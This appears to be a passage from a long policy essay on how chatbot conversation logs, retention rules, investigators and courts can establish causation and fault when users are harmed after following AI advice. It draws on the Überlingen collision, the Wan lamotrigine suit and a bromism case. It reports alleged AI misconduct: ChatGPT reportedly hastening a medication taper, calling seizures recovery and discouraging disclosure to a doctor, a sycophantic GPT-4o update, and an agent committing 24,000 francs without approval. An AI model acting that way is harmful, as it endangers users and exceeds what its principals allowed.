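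For each question an investigator will ask, the table below lists the record they can use to answer it. The last column shows the forms of partial following for which that record matters most.

| Link | Question | Record | Forms that need it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | What did the user see? | The text as displayed, with its warnings, images and layout | All six |
| Advice | Which system produced it? | Exact model version, system prompt (the company's standing instructions) and dates of changes | All six |
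| Advice | What other information did the model receive? | Saved memory, earlier chats, uploaded files, retrieved web pages | Combining, extending |
| Advice | How likely was this answer? | Sampling settings and random-number states | All six |
| Advice | Did the company's software detect a danger? | Safety-classifier results and any action that followed | Omitting a step, ignoring a warning |
| Advice | Were there other versions of the answer? | Edited questions and regenerated answers | Changing a quantity, ignoring a warning |
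| Uptake | What was the user trying to do? | Opening message and later descriptions of the task | Extending |
| Uptake | What did the user report doing? | Follow-up messages that mention doses, steps or times | Omitting a step, changing a quantity, acting late |
| Uptake | Did the user hesitate? | Stated doubts and requests for reassurance | Ignoring a warning |
| Uptake | Who else influenced the user? | Mentions of doctors, friends, websites and products | Combining |
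| Conduct | What did the user have to hand? | Purchases, photographs, equipment found afterwards | Omitting a step, combining |
| Conduct | When did the user act? | Phone and watch data, call records | Acting late |
| Conduct | How much did the user take or use? | Toxicology, pill counts, leftover mixture | Changing a quantity, combining |
| Conduct | What did other people see or hear? | Witnesses, messages to friends | Omitting a step, extending, ignoring a warning |
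| Harm | What caused the injury? | Medical or engineering examination | All six |

Skipped steps are the hardest departures from advice to find in a conversation, because people seldom mention them. The best evidence may be a later message that would make no sense if the user had done the step. For example, if a car owner who was told to use stands writes "it's wobbling, should I hold it?", there are probably no stands under the car. If the chatbot asks about the stands before answering, the owner's reply will show what they knew.

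### The developer's part of the record

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers should keep for investigators. They wrote about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves using tools such as a web browser, and they group the information into three categories:

- Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including prompts, web pages, filter results, reasoning traces and timestamps.
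- System documentation and access covers training methods, change logs, the exact version and its settings. After a severe incident, it can extend to access to the model itself.
- Tool information describes the tools the agent used, what they returned and any errors.

They also recommend that an incident report name the exact version, give harmless settings such as the random seed, and include redacted logs. The developer would hold back the complete logs and the change logs until an investigator asks for them.

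Most of this also applies to a chatbot that only gives advice. Tool information matters less, though it could settle the car case if the chatbot copied the wrong jacking point from a website. The developer would then need a copy of the page as it was that day, because the site's owner may have corrected it later.

A model's name is not specific enough to identify the system a person used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes, each beneficial on its own, had combined badly. Two people who asked "GPT-4o" about stopping a medicine a week apart could have used versions that differed considerably in how readily they agreed with users. Without the version and the change log, an investigator could easily test the wrong version.

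The displayed text can also differ from what the model generated. An app may hide the end of a long answer behind a button, or a filter may remove a sentence. To find out whether the car owner could have missed the instruction about stands, an investigator needs the app's layout on that kind of phone. Recording how far every user scrolls would be much more intrusive and still wouldn't establish that anyone read the sentence.

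Developers need to log what the system had saved about the user, because it can change who appears careless. Suppose the traveller who added an allergy pill in June had mentioned hay fever in March, and the system had stored it. A log of only the June conversation would not show that the company had reason to expect the pill.

A record of regenerated answers can help either side. An owner who regenerated the answer three times, and saw two answers that required stands and one that left them out, may have been looking for the convenient answer. But the same record shows that the system gave inconsistent safety advice within a minute.

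Safety classifiers are programs that score messages for signs of danger. If a company did not act on a high score, that score is damaging evidence against it, so the company has a reason not to keep the scores. But a low score on an ordinary-looking message supports an argument that the harm was hard to foresee, so a company that discards its scores also loses evidence in its favour.

Developers should also log reasoning traces, the working that many models write before they answer. If a trace includes a note that the user has not named the make of car, it would support the owner's complaint that the system should have asked. Ezell and colleagues caution that such traces do not always reflect the process that produced the answer, so a trace with no mention of the make proves little.

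The framework lists users' prompts, along with web pages and tools, as evidence about the context of an incident. It doesn't cover their other use when a model gives advice for a person to carry out, where the prompts are often also the developer's only evidence of whether and how the person followed it. A developer that redacts prompts heavily therefore removes most of the information about what the person did.

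### Wan: a full log and an uncertain death

The suit over Bowen Wan's death shows how large a log can get. Reporters at The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages, which would take one person more than 750 hours to read at ten seconds each.

KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports the allegation that Wan, who was 31, followed a schedule created with ChatGPT that took her from her regular dose of lamotrigine to none in about 25 days. No doctor had recommended it. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), she was about to lose her job and feared that her trouble with memory and speech would make it hard to find another. Her family alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, called her seizures and other symptoms part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell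 her doctor about the plan.

WPXI reports that the Times found she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually it did not. Her repeated questions are good evidence that the answers mattered to her, since someone with a settled plan has little reason to keep asking. OpenAI could reply that the questions also show she knew the plan was risky.

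The total, like the rival counts in the *Raine* case, is less informative than the sequence. An investigator should match each concern with the reply and with what Wan did next. If she booked an appointment after one of the replies that recommended doctors, that would suggest she would have followed the same advice at other times. If she ignored every such reply, OpenAI's position on causation would be much stronger.

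The sequence could also show whether she or ChatGPT initiated each dose reduction. She wanted to reduce the dose before ChatGPT drafted anything, so the first cut may have been her idea, but the parents say that ChatGPT accelerated the taper. If the faster schedule first appears in one of ChatGPT's replies, she was following its advice when she sped up. If she announced a larger cut and ChatGPT only adjusted the remaining dates, she had departed from the schedule and ChatGPT had accommodated the change. Developers can't tell which happened from a log that keeps only the latest version of the schedule.

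A schedule in a chat does not prove what she swallowed. The reporters could compare it with a post-mortem drug level, which is far better evidence of what she took than anything she typed, but a blood level mostly reflects doses from the last few days of life. The body typically removes half of a dose of lamotrigine in about 30 hours when the person takes no interacting drugs, so about 6% remains after five days.

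Suppose the schedule reduced a 400 mg dose evenly to zero over 25 days and ended on the day of death. Someone who followed it exactly would have about 5% of their usual level left. Someone who took the full dose for 18 days and then stopped abruptly would have about 2%. Drug levels can change after death, so a laboratory might not be able to tell the two apart, even though the second person would have abandoned the schedule for something more dangerous.

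A count of the remaining tablets would distinguish the even taper from the abrupt stop more clearly, because the taper uses about 5,000 mg and the abrupt stop uses 7,200 mg, a difference of about twenty-two 100 mg tablets. Dated messages in which she reported each dose would also help. Together, the drug level, the tablet count and the messages could make it fairly certain how much of the advice she followed.

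The cause of death would remain uncertain. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which doctors diagnose largely by ruling out other causes, so the diagnosis does not show whether the taper contributed.

The older messages may be more useful here than those about the taper. Wan wrote to ChatGPT so often in 2025 that the log may show how frequently she had seizures before she began to cut the dose. A sharp rise in seizures during the taper would be strong evidence that it had made her condition more dangerous, because frequent convulsive seizures are the best-known risk factor for this kind of death. People do not report every seizure, and some happen in their sleep, so phone and watch data and her family's recollections would need to supplement the messages. The Straits Times describes a call in early February in which she suddenly went silent while arguing with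 her father, and the phone company's record could date the call to the second.

### The bromide case: a certain poisoning and no log

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a case with the opposite problem. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he soon began to hallucinate. Doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many medicines contained bromide.

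The evidence about his body and conduct was excellent. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He told the doctors he had decided to cut chloride from his diet after reading about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride). For three months he had used sodium bromide he bought online. His symptoms improved over three weeks in hospital as his blood chemistry returned to normal.

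The doctors had no copy of the conversation. The man said he had read, after consulting ChatGPT, that bromide can replace chloride. From the dates, the doctors thought he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a statement that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

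This test shows that one of the two candidate versions could produce such an answer, but not how often it did. The doctors did not know the man's wording and accepted that they would never know with certainty what he had read.

His blood would have contained the same amount of bromide after any of three possible conversations, but how he used the advice would differ. He may have asked for a substitute for table salt in food and received bromide as the answer, in which case he simply followed bad advice. He may have asked a general chemistry question and received an answer about cleaning products, which the doctors considered likely. In that case he applied the advice to food, which it didn't cover. Or the answer may have said that bromide is poisonous, and he ignored the warning.

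Asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its service terms. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* quotes the statement that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The terms don't show what the chatbot told him either. A few minutes reading the log would probably have shown which of the three conversations took place. In Wan's case, by contrast, another 100,000 messages would not help identify the cause of death unless they contained reports of her seizures.

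### Can a log sort fault?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that courts could use logs to decide who should answer for harm involving an agent. Under Yao's proposal, courts would classify the step that caused the harm by using the log to answer four questions. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The table applies the four questions to this agent and to the car owner's chatbot.

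| Yao's question | Davos agent | Chatbot that gives a jacking point |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall objective? | Yes, to get a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, to look at an oil leak |
| Do logged subgoals or tool calls connect it to the harmful step? | Yes, the messages and the negotiation | No, because the owner carried out every step |
| Was the step within the system's stated abilities and permissions? | Probably not, unless he had allowed it to commit money | The question hardly applies, since the chatbot only wrote text |
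| Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes, a large payment | The owner chose to act, but without knowing that the point was wrong |

The questions work well in the agent case. Answering them reveals a payment that served the user's goal but that he had never approved, and points to the developer who let the system agree to it. They help very little in the car case. The log doesn't record the most important event, the owner reaching under the car without stands, and under the second question that event would count as unconnected to anything the system did.

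Yao puts people who follow an AI system's instructions in a separate category and applies a different test to them, borrowed from the law on professionals who rely on specialists. Under this test, the developer should bear more of the fault if the interface hid the answer's uncertainty and sources, and the user should bear more if the interface disclosed them and the user didn't check. Yao's main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

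That test suits lawyers much better than car owners. A lawyer can look up a decision in a few minutes and has a professional duty to do so. The car owner asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer, and a "please verify" label does not give them a way to check it. The test also treats people as either checking advice or accepting it, so it is not obvious how to apply it to someone who follows the advice about the jacking point but skips the stands.

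Two parts of the proposal are still useful for advice. Classifying each step separately is better than labelling the whole incident, for the same reason that an adherence record has a row for each instruction. The log should also preserve the signs of uncertainty that the user saw. A version of the four questions for advice could be:

- What did the user say they wanted to achieve?
- Did the answer recommend the step that did the harm, or did the user add it?
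- What warnings and signs of uncertainty were on the screen when the user decided?
- Did the user report a departure from the advice, and what did the system reply?

In the car case, the answer recommended the jacking point without expressing uncertainty and included an instruction to use stands. The owner reported nothing. On this basis, a court could attribute the wrong jacking point to the company and the missing stands to the owner, but it would need the engineer's evidence to determine whether either affected the outcome. In Wan's case, the second and fourth questions would matter most, because the parties will presumably dispute who accelerated the taper and how ChatGPT responded to her symptoms.

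Yao also notes that the company most likely to be a defendant controls the main evidence. If logs are missing or selective, the proposal would let a court treat this as evidence of a defective design, presume that the missing logs were unfavourable, or shift the burden of proof to the company. By contrast, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it.

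The stricter rule seems right when a user has asked for deletion. A developer should not lose a lawsuit because it honoured the request, and punishing it would encourage every company to keep everything. Yao's presumption is more attractive when a company keeps conversations for its own commercial purposes but discards the classifier results that might embarrass it. The proposal has no track record yet, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against court decisions.

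### Privacy, deletion and temporary chats

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a medication taper also contains a lot of other personal information. The Straits Times reported that Wan sometimes wrote to ChatGPT for hours, late into the night. Conversations like these mention relatives, lovers and colleagues who never agreed to be included in a log. Hackers, the police and opponents in lawsuits unrelated to any injury also want access to them.

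Limiting an investigator to the relevant messages helps, but relevance is hard to define. Her messages about seizures a year before the taper may be the best evidence of the taper's effect. The developer can reduce the intrusion by having a neutral person search the whole log and release only the messages that bear on agreed questions.

Developers already delete some conversations quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for some approved customers. At that time, OpenAI kept ordinary ChatGPT conversations in the user's history until the user deleted them, and removed deleted and temporary chats from its systems within about 30 days.

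The conflict between privacy and preserving evidence is sharpest for temporary chats. People are likely to use them for their most embarrassing questions, including those about drugs and self-harm. Keeping these chats for years would break the promise that led people to ask, but if they were deleted at once, an injured user would have only their own memory as evidence, and the company could say the conversation never happened. A short, clearly stated delay before deletion is a reasonable compromise.

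When the developer stores nothing, the lack of a record is easier to fix if another company deploys the model. For example, if a clinic offers patients a chatbot built on the developer's service, the developer can require the clinic to keep its own record. Without that requirement, neither company may have a log.

Broad preservation orders can reduce the privacy of people who have nothing to do with a case. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to save new chats lasted until late September, and in the meantime millions of people outside the case could not permanently delete their chats. A legal hold after an injury can be far narrower because it concerns one person's account.

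Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but a company can keep data it needs to establish, pursue or defend a legal claim. That exception would not justify keeping every conversation in case somebody sues.

### Access for bereaved families

When the user has died, the log may be the only record of what they were thinking. Relatives often don't know the user's password and may not know the conversations exist. If the user chose temporary chats, the developer may delete them soon after the death.

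Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a similar case in 2018. A 15-year-old girl had died after an underground train hit her in Berlin, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had meant to kill herself. The court held that her parents had inherited her contract with Facebook, and with it the right to see the account. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot account, and more easily, because the user was not writing to another person who might expect the messages to stay private.

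Many American states have the opposite default. Under laws modelled on a 2015 uniform act, an executor can generally obtain the contents of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person consented, for example through an account setting or in a will, which few people in their twenties have. It is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under these laws.

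One good reason not to hand over everything automatically is that some people tell a chatbot things precisely because they don't want their parents to know. A developer can remove most of the urgency by preserving the records first and leaving the question of access for later. When it learns of a death, it should immediately stop all deletion from the account, which reveals nothing to anyone. A court or the dead person's account settings can then determine who may read what. Compelled disclosure has its own rules, but it can't recover records that no longer exist.

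### Proving that nobody changed the log

A defendant that holds the evidence can alter it, and a user can easily fake screenshots. Hash functions help protect against both. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

The developer can link the fingerprints into a chain. For the nth message it calculates:

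message fingerprint(n) = H(message(n), salt(n))

chain value(n) = H(chain value(n − 1), message fingerprint(n))

H is the hash function, and the salt is a random secret number. Each chain value depends on all the earlier ones, so altering the third message changes every value from the third onwards. If the developer deposits the latest value with an independent body every day, the developer cannot later rewrite an old message without creating a mismatch with the deposited values.

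The salt makes this compatible with deletion. Without it, someone could guess a short message such as "yes", calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matched. When the developer deletes a message, it also deletes its own copy of the salt but keeps the fingerprint, so the chain stays intact. If the user has exported the conversation with its salts, anyone can check that the export is genuine, so the user can prove what the chatbot told them even after the company has deleted the text.

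A chain shows only that nobody has changed the records since the developer made them. It cannot show whether the system recorded the wrong text or failed to record the classifier results.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and to monitor both the system after its release and its use. Article 19 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

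The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 changes postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

A general chatbot that answers a question about a car jack is not a high-risk system under the Act, which classifies systems largely by the provider's intended purpose, as described in its instructions and advertising. OpenAI said in reply to the bromide case that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that statement also helps keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk category. If Wan and the man with bromism had lived in Europe with the new duties in force, the Act would probably not have required OpenAI to log either conversation.

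Even where Article 12 applies, it does not explicitly require the log to contain the conversation. It specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A medical chatbot might comply with a log of session times, errors and version numbers, which would leave most of the questions in the table unanswered.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was circulating as a draft in 2025, and European standards bodies planned to use it to support Article 12. An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, so it would not by itself extend the logging duty to ordinary chatbots.

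### Retention in tiers

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and longer when an investigation needs them or when an agent works in a riskier setting. The following tiers adapt that idea to advice. The periods are judgments and could reasonably be somewhat longer or shorter.

| Tier | What it covers | What the developer keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
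| System records | The product itself, with no user data | Model versions, system prompts, app layouts, change logs | Ten years |
| Routine | Deleted and temporary chats | The full record, with very few staff able to read it | 30 days |
| Higher risk | Deleted and temporary chats about medicines, self-harm, mains electricity and similar dangers | The full record, including classifier results | Six months |
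| Legal hold | The account of anyone whose injury or death somebody has reported | Everything above, and a working copy of the model | Until any claim ends or the time limit for suing has passed |

Developers should keep a conversation's technical record for as long as the user keeps the conversation in their history. They should keep system records for ten years, which doesn't reduce anyone's privacy and matches the period for which the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation.

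The two cases suggest that 30 days is too short for medical advice. If Wan had used temporary chats and the 25-day schedule had ended on the day she died, 12 February, the developer would have deleted the first day's conversation on about 17 February, leaving her parents five days to find it. The man with bromism had used sodium bromide for three months before he went to hospital, so under a 30-day rule the developer would have deleted the conversation long before a doctor could ask about it. A six-month rule would probably have preserved both conversations.

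Six months will still be too short for some people. California normally allows two years to sue over a personal injury, but if a user deleted a chat and complained a year later, the chat would be gone. The higher-risk tier also requires software to sort private conversations by subject. Some users will dislike this, and the software will sometimes make mistakes. The developer should tell users about the longer period before they type anything, because a person who expects deletion in 30 days could fairly complain if the company keeps a chat about self-harm for six months.

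A user, relative, doctor or lawyer should be able to request a hold through a form in the app, and the company should start one itself if its staff learn of a death from the news. The company needs little proof of identity to start a hold, because preserving messages doesn't disclose them, but it can require much stronger proof before releasing any. A hospital that suspected bromism could have asked for a hold on the first day, with consent from the patient or someone entitled to act for him.

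The hold must cover the model version as well as the messages, so that an investigator can replay the conversation. One stored copy of each version can serve every claim about it, so the expense of storing models does not grow with the number of users.

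## Who investigates, and what makes a finding credible

Someone has to interpret the log a developer preserves, and a developer that does this alone is judging its own product. Aviation faced the same problem long ago. In one of its best-documented accidents, two crews received automated instructions less than a minute before a collision, and only one crew followed them.

### The Überlingen collision

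On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet, and the same air traffic controller in Zurich was handling them. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if two are about to collide, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

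Germany's federal bureau for air accidents, the BFU, investigated the collision. According to its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the controller noticed the danger late and ordered the Tupolev to descend only 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. On the Tupolev, which had just started to descend, one pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying briefly pulled the control column back. The controller then repeated the order, and the pilot flying pushed the column forward again. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided.

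Everyone on board was dead, but the recorders covered each of the four links between advice and harm.

| Link | Record | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Data from the Tupolev's TCAS computer, recordings of the radio | When the crew received each of the two conflicting instructions |
| Uptake | Cockpit voice recorder | The crew noticed the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command preferred the controller's order |
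| Conduct | Flight data recorder | How the pilot moved the control column, second by second |
| Harm | Radar data, wreckage, traces of paint | The Boeing's tail struck the Tupolev's left wing and then its fuselage |

The voice recorder is the hardest of these to match in a chatbot case, because pilots discuss their decisions aloud, while a car owner who decides to work without jack stands usually leaves no record of why.

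Russian specialists helped transcribe the Tupolev's recording, and a Boeing 757 captain from Bahrain's team helped transcribe the Boeing's. Everyone involved approved the transcripts, so later disputes were mostly about what the evidence meant. Bahrain, Russia and Switzerland each disagreed with some of the conclusions, and the BFU published their objections with its report. Publication also let outsiders reanalyse the evidence. *Final Report*, a later review, applied recognised accident-analysis techniques to the findings to look for further recommendations.

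The records had gaps. A computer in Zurich sounded a collision alarm 32 seconds before the impact, but nobody in the control room noticed it, and there was no recording of the room to show why. The BFU recommended that control centres record background sound at controllers' workstations, and that the Swiss centres be able to replay exactly what a controller's screen had displayed, including the settings. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the screen replay is a record of the app's layout.

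Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, then ran three simulations of what TCAS would have done in other circumstances, using three sources of data and two analysis tools. In the full-compliance baseline, where both crews followed their first instructions accurately, the aircraft would have passed each other safely. Eurocontrol also tested a proposed software change under which TCAS would have reversed its instructions when the Tupolev kept descending. That would have prevented the collision too, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the new instruction.

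### Immediate and systemic causes

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also named systemic causes. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of the night while the other rested. That night, technicians had also switched off the controller's visual collision alarm and main telephone lines for maintenance, and he did not know the alarm was off.

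Almost all the evidence for the systemic causes came from rosters, manuals, maintenance instructions and interviews rather than the flight recorders. Similarly, a chatbot log can show that the owner received a wrong jacking point and used it, but not that the company had never tested its repair advice or had ignored complaints about it. An investigator who receives only the log will therefore tend to find causes in the conversation, where the user's departure from the advice is easy to see, and miss those inside the company.

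### What the civil courts decided

Skyguide at first blamed the Russian pilots but later accepted full responsibility and asked the families for forgiveness. Litigation continued for more than a decade. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines, because Germany had delegated control of its airspace to Skyguide. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court ruled on the legal questions.

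Skyguide's insurer also tried to make the airline share the liability. Expatica (2008) reported that the Konstanz court rejected the claim, holding that any error by the Russian pilot was "completely insignificant". The BFU had listed the crew's decision as one of two immediate causes. The two conclusions are compatible because an act can be necessary for an accident without being a good reason to hold someone liable.

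Relatives of 30 of the dead sued two American companies behind TCAS, Honeywell and ACSS, in Barcelona. Rodríguez Fernández (2015), in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*, lists the three defects they alleged: TCAS failed to reverse its instructions when it should have, its software was badly designed, and the makers' manual for pilots did not make clear that a TCAS instruction takes priority over a controller's order. The trial court accepted only the complaint about the manual, but the appeal court accepted all three.

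Spain's supreme court ended the case with *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015*. The three courts each divided responsibility for the collision differently.

| Court | Air traffic control | Russian crew | Makers of TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2010 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Appeal court, 2012 | None | None | 100% |
| Supreme court, 2015 | 50% | None | 50% |

These percentages affected the two companies differently. The Tribunal Supremo first split each family's compensation equally between them. It then halved ACSS's part because Arizona law, which governed the claim against ACSS, allows a court to assign fault to someone who was not sued in the case. It did not reduce Honeywell's part because New Jersey law, which governed the claim against Honeywell, does not allow this. For a loss of $100,000, Honeywell would pay $50,000 and ACSS $25,000.

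The court cleared the Tupolev's crew for reasons that would also apply to some chatbot users. The controller had sounded confident and had wrongly said the other aircraft was to the right when it was on the left, so the crew could reasonably have believed that a third aircraft was missing from their display. The makers' unclear manual had also influenced the airline's manual. Similarly, it is hard to blame a user for choosing between two conflicting instructions if the company never made clear which one took priority.

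The makers objected that nobody had proved a clearer manual would have prevented the accident. The court answered that, according to common experience, adequate warnings prevent the harm they warn about, and that requiring them would otherwise be pointless. This reasoning works much like an American heeding presumption, so it helps claimants but is weak as a factual finding.

The makers did defeat the claim about TCAS's software design. The change had been proposed before the collision, but American regulators did not approve an improved version until 2009, and the makers could not lawfully sell TCAS without approval. A chatbot developer could seldom use this defence, because it can usually change its model without a regulator's approval.

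### A safety inquiry and a lawsuit

Under German law, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is prevention, and the BFU said it did not intend to assign blame or liability. It could therefore name several causes without dividing responsibility between them, and address recommendations to bodies that nobody was suing. It issued its first recommendation in October 2002, three months after the collision, asking the UN's aviation agency to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. The Spanish litigation against the makers of TCAS ended more than 12 years after the collision.

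A lawsuit can compensate families, force a company to produce documents, and let each side cross-examine the other's experts. But the court considers only the claims the parties bring, and the case can settle before anyone makes a finding, as *Garcia* did.

Courts can be less reliable than safety investigators on technical facts. The BFU found no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned, and the simulations confirmed that its alerts had followed its design. The Spanish appeal court nevertheless found that TCAS, as designed, should have reversed its instructions, and the Tribunal Supremo let this finding stand. The BFU's conclusion seems more reliable on this point because it rests on recorded data and repeated simulations.

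The Tribunal Supremo also described the BFU's report as attributing negligence to the Russian crew, though the BFU had said only that their manoeuvre was a cause. This mistake is easy to make and could do great harm in a chatbot case, where a finding that the user's omission was a cause of the injury might quickly be read as a finding that the user was to blame.

American law reduces this risk by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, though litigants can use its investigators' factual reports. The main argument for such a separation is that people speak more freely to an inquiry that will not be used to make them pay damages. The drawback is that a jury may never hear the most careful analysis of what happened.

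### When a developer investigates itself

No country appears to have a body like the BFU for injuries that follow a chatbot's advice. Usually the developer investigates first, and sometimes nobody else does. The results may be honest and still have serious weaknesses:

- The developer chooses the question. "Could the user have found this elsewhere?" leads to a more comfortable answer than "Would correct advice have prevented the injury?"
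- It chooses which records to release, so outsiders cannot tell whether 100 referrals to a helpline are typical of the conversation.
- Its employees may be reluctant to record a mistake that a claimant's lawyer could later read.
- It has little reason to look for systemic causes, such as a rushed release, that would embarrass the managers who receive the report.

Skyguide's first explanation of the collision shows the danger of relying on such an account. It blamed the people who had departed from the automated advice, who had died and could not reply. OpenAI's answer in the *Raine* case also blames a user who has died, relying on the chat history. The answer may still be right, but someone other than OpenAI should read the full history before a court accepts it.

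Developers have good reasons to want some control over investigations. Outsiders may not understand how the model, its instructions and its filters interact. Even OpenAI struggled to explain why its April 2025 update had made its model so flattering. Logs may contain private information about other people. System prompts can be commercially valuable, and publishing the threshold at which a safety filter intervenes would help people stay just below it.

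These are reasons to involve the developer and protect some of the evidence, but not to let the developer decide the outcome. The American safety board invites manufacturers to contribute technical staff to its investigations but excludes their lawyers and insurers. An AI investigation could work the same way. The developer's engineers would explain the system and run the replays under supervision, and an independent investigator would choose the tests and write the conclusions. The investigator could read confidential material on the company's premises and publish a version without personal details or filter settings.

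### Rules that bring out evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other if the demand is proportionate to the stakes. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. The process is powerful but expensive, and it generally starts only after somebody has sued, when the conversation log may no longer exist.

Courts in much of Europe have weaker powers to order disclosure. Directive 2024/2853 strengthens these powers in the European Union for cases about defective products, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so a model's release date may matter. A substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release, but the parties will often disagree about whether an update was substantial.

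Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The car owner might make the claim plausible with a screenshot, photographs of the jack and a mechanic's note. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets. The company can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for that evidence, so an owner who demands the full log may have to hand over photographs, messages and receipts that show how they usually lift cars.

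Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but then provides several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The court presumes a causal link if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
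- The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they are trying to prove is likely.

The company can rebut each of these. A fall is a typical result of using the wrong jacking point, so once the owner had proved the defect, the company would have to show that the defect made no difference. The lack of jack stands would not be enough to show that. The company would have a stronger case if it proved that the jack sank into soft ground, or that the owner had always lifted the car at that point.

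The presumption of a causal link could have been especially useful in Bowen Wan's case if she had lived in Europe and used a model covered by the new rules. Her family could have argued that epilepsy is so complex that the effect of a medication taper is excessively difficult to prove. They would still have had to show that an effect was likely, and the court would have decided how much evidence that required.

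The disclosure rule covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that lawfully deleted a conversation after 30 days has nothing to disclose and, on a natural reading, has still complied. Without a duty to keep logs, the rule may reward companies that keep very little.

The directive also may not cover bad advice. Its preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the 1985 directive, an Austrian newspaper column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer will compare its chatbot's answer to the column. A faulty measuring instrument may be a better comparison, since the software itself produces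 the wrong answer, but no court seems to have settled this.

Under Article 13, a company's liability to the injured person does not fall because a third party, such as a friend who suggests an extra fast, also contributed. The injured person's own fault may reduce it, even to zero. The directive gives no formula for the reduction and no cut-off at 50%, so national courts will have to decide how much the missing stands should reduce the owner's compensation. The 1985 directive has a similar rule on third parties. If that directive had governed the Überlingen claims, Zurich's mistakes would not have reduced the amount the families could recover from ACSS.

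Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If another state misses the deadline, claimants there generally could not enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and a claimant might have to seek compensation from the state instead.

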